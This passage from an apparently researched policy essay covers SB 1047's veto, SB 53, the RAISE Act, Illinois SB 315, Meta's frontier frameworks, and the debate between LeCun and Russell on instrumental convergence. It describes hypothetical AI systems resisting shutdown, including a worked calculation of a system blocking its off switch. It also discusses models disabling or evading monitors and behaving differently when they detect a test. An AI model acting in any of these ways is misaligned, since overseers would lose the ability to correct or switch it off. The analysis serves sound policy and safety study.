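Ramaswamy argued that the bill would burden start-ups, drive companies out of California and violate the US Constitution by interfering with interstate commerce. He also objected to requiring officers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, a penalty legislators later dropped. In one section, he made three complaints about what he called the "kill switch".

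One complaint was that the duty applied to every covered model "whether in the control of the developer or not", contrary to what Wiener had claimed. The wording at the time allowed this reading, because it specified the developer's control only for derivatives. The committee's staff had clearly meant to exclude downloaded copies, and the final text resolved the complaint by excluding them expressly.

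Ramaswamy also argued that developers would have to build a kill switch into all their models, because they can't know before training whether a model will be covered. This is hard to believe. The thresholds were amounts of computing power and money, and a company would know if it was about to spend more than $100 million on computing.

His remaining complaint was about security. He compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit as easily as governments can. This would have been a strong objection to Russell's 2023 proposal to senators that every copy of an open model contain code letting a regulator terminate it. It is much weaker against SB 1047. The committee's staff had explained that a developer could build the shutdown into the hardware that trains or runs a model, and a company can turn off its own servers without putting a backdoor in anyone's software.

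Ramaswamy did not consider anywhere in the section why someone might need to shut a model down. If Andreessen was right that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, his firm could have argued that a switch against rogue models was pointless. Its lawyer argued instead that the switch was expensive and unsafe. The firm's fullest statement on the bill leaves out its best-known claim about AI, perhaps because a legal officer preparing for a court case will prefer arguments that a judge can decide.

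The letter does share another argument with Andreessen's essay. Ramaswamy wrote that existing law already punishes people who build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks, so a new law aimed at the technology "rather than penalizing bad conduct" would add little. Existing law does cover misuse, where there is somebody to prosecute. But when a model acts with limited human oversight, there may be no one with the intent those crimes require, and the bill's drafters wrote their clause to cover that gap. The firm's claim that existing law is enough therefore holds only if people cause all the harm. Ramaswamy did not defend that assumption, though the no-drive claim would have given it some support.

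### Lofgren's letters

Of the bill's opponents, members of Congress came closest to discussing loss of control. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the bill "seems heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable problems such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also described the science of AI safety as "still in its infancy", with no standard evaluations that developers could use to determine whether a system might cause a critical harm.

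Lofgren's argument is a substitute for the claim that AI has no drive for power. She set existential risk aside because it was hypothetical, and expressed no view about what AI systems want. She allowed that the dangers of releasing some models might justify the precaution, but added that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

However, her evidence was not about loss of control. She cited the marginal-risk paper by Kapoor and colleagues for the claim that there is little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, but that paper had excluded AI takeover from its scope. She also cited NTIA for the view that government should not restrict open models, though NTIA had said it could not yet discuss evasion of human control in any depth. Neither source had examined the danger and found it small, although someone reading the congresswoman's letter in Sacramento could easily have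 supposed that both had.

Lofgren also warned that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models, because no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could turn off at any time. Entrepreneurs already do this when they build on a closed model through a company's programming interface. Her warning would have been serious for downloaded models, but seven weeks earlier the Assembly committee had tried to exclude them.

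On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom with their objections and, according to Platformer, urged him to veto the bill. Four days later, after another round of amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly. They welcomed the changes but still found no "sound evidentiary basis" for the bill's core functions. They now objected that the bill concentrated on "speculative misuse", and they no longer mentioned existential risk. To prevent chemical or biological attacks, they recommended federal controls on the physical tools that an attacker needs. Such controls might well prevent those attacks better than rules on models would, but they would do little about a model that causes damage through computers.

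A footnote to the letter contains a hint of the argument that powerful AI is a long way off. In it, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo wrote that statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of sudden new abilities and "sparks" of general intelligence in language models. They cited this as an example of disagreement among researchers, and did not argue that future models would be harmless.

They also called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and gave this as a reason not to legislate. The bill's supporters would have agreed with the description but seen it as a reason to legislate. The Assembly committee's staff had quoted a warning from CNAS that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later looked back at SB 1047, it quoted a more balanced view, that early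 measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared if AI improves suddenly.

### LeCun and the bill's supporters

LeCun opposed the bill on X, making essentially the same case as Sherman but much more bluntly than Meta, his employer. He argued that governments should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. If developers were liable for bad uses of products that others built on their models, he wrote, they would stop distributing open-source AI, which would hurt start-ups and academic research far more than Meta.

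LeCun also attacked the people behind the bill. He called existential risk an illusion promoted by a handful of think-tanks, and said most researchers thought it was nonsense or at least premature. When more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill in September, he attributed their support to inexperience and exaggerated ideas of how quickly AI would advance. LeCun had often told interviewers that intelligence brings no desire to dominate, but here he relied on the claim that human-level AI was far off, which makes these remarks substitute arguments.

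The two arguments had different implications for SB 1047. If dangerous machines are decades away, a law with a high threshold does little harm in the meantime, and legislators can keep it until it is needed. In June 2024 the committee's staff put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used for any existing model. The bill's provisions on autonomous harm look unnecessary at any threshold if machines will never seek power, however capable they become. LeCun argued that dangerous machines were decades away, which gave legislators less reason to remove those provisions permanently.

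Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun's fellow Turing Award winner, drew on his own experience to answer the point about distance. He said that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, had foreseen how far the methods behind ChatGPT would go. He called the bill a sensible way to balance AI's promise against its risks. In August he joined Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in a letter that described the bill as the bare minimum for effective regulation.

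Bengio made the case at more length in Fortune that month, replying to an article by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had argued that the bill would damage open source and academic research. He called the bill a light-touch first step, noting that it applied only to the largest models and relied on developers to assess their own risks. Like Wiener, he was trying to reassure people that compliance would be easy, and arguing about whether machines might seek power would not have helped with that.

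The table sorts the main opposition documents by what they contain on loss of control.

| Opponent | Date (2024) | Main argument | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | May | Developers can't shut down models that others have downloaded | Silent |
| Sherman, for Meta | 25 June | Tests don't exist, and liability would discourage open release | Silent in the passages journalists quoted |
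| Andreessen Horowitz | 2 August | The bill burdens start-ups, and existing law is enough | Silent on why a model might need stopping |
| Lofgren | 7 August | The risks are hypothetical and the science is immature | Substitute argument |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | 8 August | Duties are vague, and developers can't control users | Silent |
| Lofgren and Eshoo | 19 August | The bill has no sound basis in evidence | Substitute argument, covering the bill as a whole |
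| LeCun, on X | June to September | Liability would end open source, and existential risk is an illusion | Substitute argument |

### Newsom's veto

After the bill passed, opponents repeated the arguments about open source in their requests for a veto. The AI Alliance restated its concerns from May in a public statement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* of a patchwork of regulations that developers of open models might find impossible to comply with. An online petition, *Open Letter*, predicted that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and deter investment.

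Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to its thresholds. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wanted regulation based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

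None of these reasons implies that AI has no drive for power. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he said he disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. If anything, his complaint about small models was a reason for a wider law. A year later he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills on frontier models.

Two of Newsom's reasons do resemble what opponents had told him. The AI Alliance and the California Chamber of Commerce had asked the state to regulate high-risk applications, and Lofgren had asked for a firmer basis in evidence. At a technology conference earlier in September, Newsom had asked which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. Lofgren had drawn the same distinction throughout her letter of 7 August. He had also worried at the conference about a chilling effect on open source, but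 he did not give that as a reason in his message.

Even this is weak evidence that the campaign changed his mind. He had warned against over-regulating AI at a San Francisco summit in May, Korte and Gardiner reported, before Meta or Lofgren wrote to anyone in Sacramento about the bill. He may have been looking for reasons he already partly believed.

The evidence that the no-drive claim influenced the veto is even weaker. Newsom or his staff may have come across the claim in newspapers or podcasts, and lobbyists could have repeated it in private meetings. But it does not appear in his veto message, in the full letters from the bill's leading opponents, or in the parts of Meta's letter that journalists quoted. LeCun, the claim's most prominent defender, used other arguments when he attacked the bill. On the public record, opponents defeated the bill without having to persuade anyone that AI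 would never try to escape human control.

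## Loss of control in the laws and company frameworks that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and exactly a year later he signed a law that explicitly mentions loss of control. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same wording, and the European Union has listed it among the risks for developers to assess. Even Meta has added it to its own safety framework. But the new state laws mostly require developers to publish what they are doing about the danger, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to withhold a model that was too dangerous.

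### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, the same figure as in SB 1047. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" by its scale and its cause. A developer's model must threaten to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

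- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- be "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

SB 53's clause on evading control goes further than SB 1047, which covered autonomous harm only where the same conduct would be a crime if a human did it. If a model resisted a shutdown and caused a billion-dollar accident, SB 53 would apply even if a person could not be prosecuted for doing the same. "Evading" also describes behaviour, so a developer can apply the definition without deciding whether the model wanted anything. The law says that AI models produce their outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's statement that AI has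 no goals, although an objective in this sense can be as simple as getting a high score in a boat-racing game.

The legislature's findings in SB 1047 had mentioned only misuse. In SB 53, legislators wrote of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave loss of control as an example alongside hacking and biological attacks. They credited a report on frontier AI policy prepared for Newsom. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a research report on defining and preparing for the problem, also traces the law's treatment of loss of control to an earlier mention in that report. The California report included the subject even though Rishi Bommasani, the first author the playbook cites for it, had also worked on the 2024 paper on marginal risk, which set AI takeover aside as speculative.

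Legislators could read about the bill's control evasion clause in the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which listed control evasion alongside weapons and autonomous crime.

The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and two of the four kinds concern control. One is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. The other is a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The second kind does not require an injury, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

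A developer might therefore have nothing to report if its agent broke into another company's computers, as long as the agent injured no one, didn't deceive the developer, and caused no more than $1 billion in damage. The law also doesn't define "loss of control," and *The Loss of Control Playbook* found no clear, common definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. Two developers could reasonably disagree about whether an accident was a loss of control or merely a bug.

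The law's other main duties require a large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and what it does when a model crosses them. When it releases a model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

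This approach addresses two of the objections to SB 1047. Meta's Rob Sherman had complained that the bill required developers to meet standards that didn't exist, and under SB 53 developers set their own thresholds. Open-source advocates had objected to a duty to shut models down, and SB 53 doesn't contain one. A developer can choose lenient thresholds and still comply, but it would have trouble justifying a framework that omitted loss of control, because the risks it must describe include a model that evades control.

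### Open weights under SB 53

SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and publishing the weights allows all of these. A large developer that publishes a model's weights must therefore publish its risk summaries no later than the weights. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can have an open model tested before it has to publish the summaries.

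The words "or user" in the definition matter most for open models. The developer has no control over a downloaded copy, but the copy could still evade its user's control, which the definition covers. The rule on deceptive models is narrower because it applies only when a model deceives its developer. A downloaded copy that deceives its user would count as an incident only if someone was injured or the harm was catastrophic.

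Even then, the developer has to report an incident only after discovering it, and may never hear about one involving a copy on someone else's server. The person who altered the copy will usually have no duties under SB 53, because a "frontier developer" is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. Altering a model can take far less, and Bengio told senators that removing Llama 2's safeguards cost a few hundred dollars. As with SB 1047, most of the protection has to come before release, but SB 53 does not hold the original developer responsible for what other people's fine-tuning does to the model.

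The legislature recognised that its threshold might miss models from smaller companies or behind the frontier, which it found may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, after considering the views of the open-source community and others.

### New York and Illinois

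New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027.

The final law covers loss of control more explicitly than the first version did, even though those negotiations gave opponents a chance to get it removed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original definition of harm referred to weapons and autonomous conduct. The amendment replaced it with California's definition, which includes the clause on evading the control of a developer or user.

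The amended version of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the finding about catastrophic risk but omits California's examples, which included "loss of control", hacking and biological attacks. Loss of control remains in the list of incidents that developers must report. Since the omission also covers other risks and the reporting requirement remains, the change shouldn't be read as a concession to people who think AI has no drive for power.

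The RAISE Act exempts universities doing academic research and a state research consortium, but not open-weight models. Hochul's agreement with lawmakers does include an allowance that suits these models. Under the terms reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified may describe the limits of its own knowledge. This is sensible, since Meta would have little way of knowing what a stranger did to a copy of its model. The New York Legislature also preserved a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

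The Illinois General Assembly followed in 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk and its list of incidents. Under the act, sharing a model with outsiders mainly for research does not count as deployment, which makes it easier for developers to give weights to researchers before publishing them. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

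The main novelty in the Illinois law is an annual audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require large developers to hire independent auditors. Auditors cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must be able to see unredacted documents. But they judge whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

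| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining or reasonably believing that it occurred | 72 hours after learning enough to believe that it occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
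| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

Most of the bargaining that local journalists described was over the audit. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency. Legislators clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. They also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. These changes affect how the law works and who can enforce it, but control evasion stayed in the definition.

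The three laws show that enough legislators accepted the definition as part of a larger bill, not that they considered the no-drive claim and rejected it. A member of the Illinois House might have voted for SB 315 out of fear of biological weapons, because publishing reports is a small burden on the industry, or to keep the state's rules in line with California's. None of these reasons requires an opinion about what AI systems want. The agreement between the states is also weaker evidence than three independent decisions would be, because New York and Illinois largely copied California's wording.

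### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which the companies it covers must assess and mitigate. The code describes this as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible sources includes deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking behaviour.

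The code therefore comes closer than the American laws to the subject of the no-drive claim, because it treats power-seeking as a possibility developers should examine. It doesn't specify what would cause such behaviour, so a developer who thinks only a malicious programmer could cause it can still follow the code. The AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those that pose systemic risk, and the models most likely to evade control are the least likely to qualify for it.

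Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. His objection was to the reach of the whole code and did not depend on any view about AI systems and power. Meta still added loss of control to its own framework nine months later, in terms close to the European ones.

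### Meta's framework of February 2025

Meta promised a framework in May 2024, when it signed international commitments on frontier AI. The framework it published the following February covered two kinds of catastrophe: cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons (Meta, 2025). Meta said this let it concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never plausibly present.

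Meta didn't name those theoretical risks. If it meant loss of control, the passage is a substitute argument; otherwise the framework doesn't address loss of control. Either way, Meta's method would have made that risk easy to miss. Meta defined threat modelling as identifying how "threat actors could leverage frontier AI", so its analysts, like users of the marginal-risk test, began with a person who wanted to do harm. Meta mentioned deception once in the framework, as an ability that might make test results unreliable, and didn't treat it as a danger in itself.

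Meta's framework included only risks that met four criteria. Meta had to be able to trace a plausible path to the outcome and simulate part of it. The outcome also had to be catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. A powerful system that nobody could bring back under control would probably meet the last three criteria. The case for leaving it out must have rested on the first criterion, and on how little anyone could simulate in early 2025.

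Under its framework, Meta would not release a model that its evaluations rated "high" risk. But those evaluations covered only hacking and weapons, so the framework would still have allowed Meta to publish the weights of a model skilled at evading its overseers.

### Loss of control in the 2026 framework

Meta replaced the framework on 8 April 2026. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced a new section on loss of control and said its standards would apply to open, closed and partly accessible models. It explained that as models advanced, it was evaluating how they perform with greater autonomy. California's law may have been another reason, since it requires a company as large as Meta to describe how it handles models that evade control, but the announcement doesn't mention the law.

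Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could significantly affect the world, and have no realistic way of recovering that ability. Meta looks for failures in people's current means of control rather than trying to list the disasters that might follow, because it thinks many routes to disaster involve the same few failures.

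It currently tracks two such failures. First, a company might lose the ability to judge whether a model is safe before deploying it, either because AI systems speed up research until new abilities appear faster than anyone can test them, or because a model behaves differently in tests than in use. Second, a company might lose the ability to monitor a model in operation. An AI system might disable its monitors "to reduce oversight and accomplish its objectives", or adapt its behaviour so that the monitors don't notice what it is doing.

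In these scenarios, the system interferes with oversight because oversight stands in the way of some other objective, as Russell had described to senators in 2023, and not because of an urge for power. In its current framework, Meta, the most prominent corporate advocate of open weights, does not accept the first step of the five-step argument, that loss of control requires a system that wants power or survival. In a footnote, Meta also assumes that a loss of control would eventually lead to catastrophic harm, because it isn't realistic to expect a system to keep performing as intended.

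Meta has promised to publish a specification of how each of its frontier models should behave, including "acquiescence to shutdown and lack of coercive power-seeking behavior", and to test whether the models comply. LeCun could accept much of this, since he always said that people must set the goals and build the guardrails. It is harder to reconcile with Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster, which implies that nobody needs to test whether AI resists shutdown.

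The two frameworks also differ in what they tell Meta to do.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| High risk | "Do not release"; first reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical risk | "Stop development" while looking for adequate safeguards | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |

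Both versions require a high-risk model to be brought down to moderate risk before release, though the 2026 wording sounds softer. This should be harder for open weights. Meta has said publicly that it protects users partly with guardrails in its products and automated monitoring of live traffic, but people who download a model can run it without either. If a model was acceptable only because of those protections, Meta couldn't publish its weights without breaking its own rule.

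### Whether openness makes a difference

Meta says that catastrophes involving hacking or weapons are more likely to come from people who misuse a model, but that loss of control may occur "with similar probability with any type of deployment", including use inside the company. Tse and colleagues relied on a similar judgment about openness when they left loss of control off their list of open-weight risks. Meta instead uses it as a reason to test every frontier model for loss of control, whether or not it plans to publish the weights.

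The judgment is plausible for the first failure that Meta tracks, because if AI research outruns safety testing, it will do so inside a laboratory before anyone decides how to release the model. It is much less convincing for the second. Once Meta publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor the copies, and the model doesn't have to evade anything. The people who run the copies may monitor them badly or not at all, and, as NTIA pointed out in 2024, they can give a model wider permissions than its developer intended. Outsiders can examine an open model more closely, which helps offset these risks, but Meta offers no figures to show that the two effects cancel out.

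Elsewhere in the framework, Meta recognises that openness can change the assessment. It promises to update a model's safety report promptly if circumstances materially alter the risk, and gives "transitioning from a closed deployment to an open release" as an example.

Muse Spark was the first model to which this could apply. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that it launched as a proprietary model, while Zuckerberg promised that open models in the same family would follow. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* includes loss of control among the evaluations that informed Meta's decision to launch. Meta concluded that the model lacked the autonomous capability to pose such risks.

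That finding, like NTIA's reasoning in 2024, was about ability, and it will need repeating as models improve. It also depended on tests that the model might have recognised. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that a version of Muse Spark from shortly before launch showed more awareness of being evaluated than any model it had observed before. Meta's framework lists this awareness among the abilities that could lead to a loss of control, because a model that detects a test can behave better during it than in actual use.

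### Muse Glimmer and the case for lower barriers

Meta resumed its campaign for open weights that summer. On 10 August it released the open model Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg published his essay on open-source AI at the same time, having made similar points in the Wall Street Journal in July.

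His policy argument was about competition with China. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) quotes him as saying that restricting access to foreign open models would not be effective. He wanted American open models to be the best in the world, which "requires removing the hurdles" that hold them back. Meta had told NTIA much the same in 2024. People can accept this argument whether or not they fear a machine takeover.

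The state laws are fairly easy for a company like Meta to comply with. They require it to publish a framework, which it already does, and to report on a model when it releases one. SB 1047 would have been harder to comply with because it would have made a developer responsible for what others did to its model. Zuckerberg also had a commercial dispute in mind. Ars Technica notes that his essay set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the federal government for help against distillation, the practice of using one model's output to train another.

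Federal law could matter more than anything in the essay. While New York was finishing the RAISE Act, politicians in Washington were debating whether to override state AI laws, a step known as preemption. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, but that many of them were captive to "special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). His accusation that the industry's allies were acting for money doesn't indicate which arguments they used.

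All three states have prepared for federal rules. California and New York can let developers report incidents under a federal standard that is about as strict as their own, or stricter. Illinois went further by allowing federal rules to replace its whole act for developers who follow them, provided those rules also require independent audits. A federal law of that kind would keep the duty to watch for models that evade control. If Congress overrode the state laws without putting anything similar in their place, that duty would disappear even if nobody had argued that AI has no drive for power.

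## Whether the absence of a drive would rule out loss of control

Even if LeCun and Zador are right that no AI system has an innate urge for power or survival, that would justify lawmakers leaving loss of control out of release rules only if a system needed such an urge to get out of control. The boat-racing program that senators heard about had no urges and still acted against its makers' intentions, though it never tried to stop anyone from switching it off. Critics of the no-drive claim think a more capable system might try to, even without an urge to survive, because it couldn't finish its task once it was off.

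### Control as a means to something else

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave this argument its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). By "drives" he means tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", while LeCun means urges of the kind that evolution gave to primates. Both men could therefore be right, because a machine might have no such urge and still tend to protect itself unless its designers counteracted that tendency.

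Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. The talk's example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win any after someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to copy itself to other machines and to acquire more computing power. It should guard its goal against changes too, because it would play less chess if someone reprogrammed it to burn books. Omohundro said the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", although it would want power only as a means to winning at chess.

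Omohundro expected this of "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system". His prediction rests on the idea that such systems will come to act like the ideal agents of economics, which score every outcome on one scale and choose the action with the highest expected score. He thought self-improving systems would move towards this because inconsistency is wasteful. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also models AI systems as ideal agents, but he is sceptical of arguments that anything capable enough must become one.

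The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the point more cautiously in 2012, writing that some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this conflates two claims, since power may be useful for many goals without it following that agents will pursue it. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Whether an AI system would have comparable scruples depends on its design and training, and can't be inferred from the claim that it has no drive for power.

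### A system with a task and an off switch

A small calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose a system gets a score of 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it does nothing about this, its expected score is:

0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

Now suppose it can block the switch, perhaps by moving to another machine. This always works, but it uses up time and computing power worth 0.02. The expected score is then:

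1 − 0.02 = 0.98

The system blocks the switch. Neither line contains a term for power or survival, and once the task is finished the system has no reason to stay on.

The designer can change the result by adding a penalty for interfering with the switch. A penalty of 0.05 is too small, because blocking still scores 0.93. With a penalty of 0.10, blocking scores 0.88 and the system leaves the switch alone. The dividing line is 0.08, the difference between 0.98 and 0.90. More generally, blocking is worthwhile only when:

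chance of switch-off × value of the task > cost of blocking + penalty

LeCun's best reply to his critics is that any competent designer would include the penalty.

### The exchange of 2019

LeCun made this reply online in 2019, when other researchers challenged him after he shared an article he had written with Zador. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. It began when a commenter, Elliot Olds, complained that LeCun had never addressed the argument that power and survival help with almost any goal.

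Russell then described a toy world in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot's best policy is to press the button, however small the chance that the human would have acted. "No hatred, no desire for power," he wrote, only the desire to fetch the coffee. The system in the calculation above would leave the switch alone if the chance of a switch-off were below 2 per cent, because blocking the switch has a downside for it. Russell's robot is more extreme because pressing the button apparently has no downside.

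LeCun answered that the robot would lose its interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. In his view, they would keep a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine behaved badly, much as societies use education and law to shape people's behaviour. If that failed, the machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine with similar computing power, built only to neutralise it, would win. He compared Russell's worry to pointing out that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked why we would be "so stupid as to not include brakes".

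This argument is much better than the one about Einstein that LeCun later gave to the Financial Times, but in making it he conceded a good deal. He did not deny that a machine with a badly chosen objective and no safeguards might resist its operators. He said that this would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build such a machine and foolish enough to leave the safeguards out. By then he and Russell were disagreeing about whether engineers would make that mistake.

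Zador instead doubted that killing the human was the best policy even for a robot without safeguards, since people might retaliate. He argued that a robot powerful enough to withstand retaliation would have many other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off should also be avoided. Russell was right, because Zador's alternative to killing the human was still a loss of control.

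The disagreement over safeguards centred on an example from Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this demonstrated his point, because a company full of capable people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun found the story unremarkable. He wrote that nobody can foresee every effect of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects emerge.

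LeCun's safeguard therefore depends more on repeatedly fixing failures than on any single penalty. That approach has worked well for most technologies, including the early jetliners that he said had lost wings. But it requires the first failures to be visible and survivable, and Bengio doubted that they always would be. He warned that as agents become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. The machine must also allow itself to be repaired. A system whose objective covers only its present task has the same reason to resist a new objective as to resist being switched off, because either could leave the task unfinished.

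The example also shows why a sensible penalty might turn out to be too small.

| Situation | Expected score if it leaves the switch alone | Expected score if it blocks the switch |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Penalty of 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Penalty of 0.10, with a 50 per cent chance that nobody notices | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Penalty of 0.10, with a 30 per cent chance of a switch-off | 0.70 | 0.88 |
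| Penalty of 0.10, with a task worth 3 | 2.70 | 2.88 |

A designer who writes the penalty into the objective can make it apply whether or not anyone notices the interference. Developers of language models mostly can't do this, because they reward and penalise the behaviour they see in training. A model might therefore learn to avoid getting caught. A designer could also make the penalty enormous, which would deal with the cases in the last two rows, but only for the kinds of interference that the penalty covers.

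LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", again citing orangutans, which don't try to dominate each other. In the example, the reason to block the switch is weak, worth only 0.08, and a modest penalty outweighs it. But that reason grows stronger as the task becomes more valuable or the operators become more likely to intervene.

Russell wanted to change the design instead of adding penalties. He favoured machines that are uncertain about what people want and avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear. In the example, this might mean a system that assumes people will switch it off only when finishing the task would be worthless to them. Blocking the switch would then gain nothing and lower the score from 0.90 to 0.88, so the system would leave the switch alone without an added penalty. This works only as long as the system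 treats its operators' judgment as more reliable than its own.

Bengio, who moderated, concluded that the main question was whether people could give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Nobody in the thread had evidence for any particular figure.

### What the theorem on power-seeking proves

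In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the computer scientist Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, said that the debaters should instead have discussed how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a machine learns to seek it. Turner was working on a mathematical treatment of the problem at the time, and his theorem deals with the best policy.

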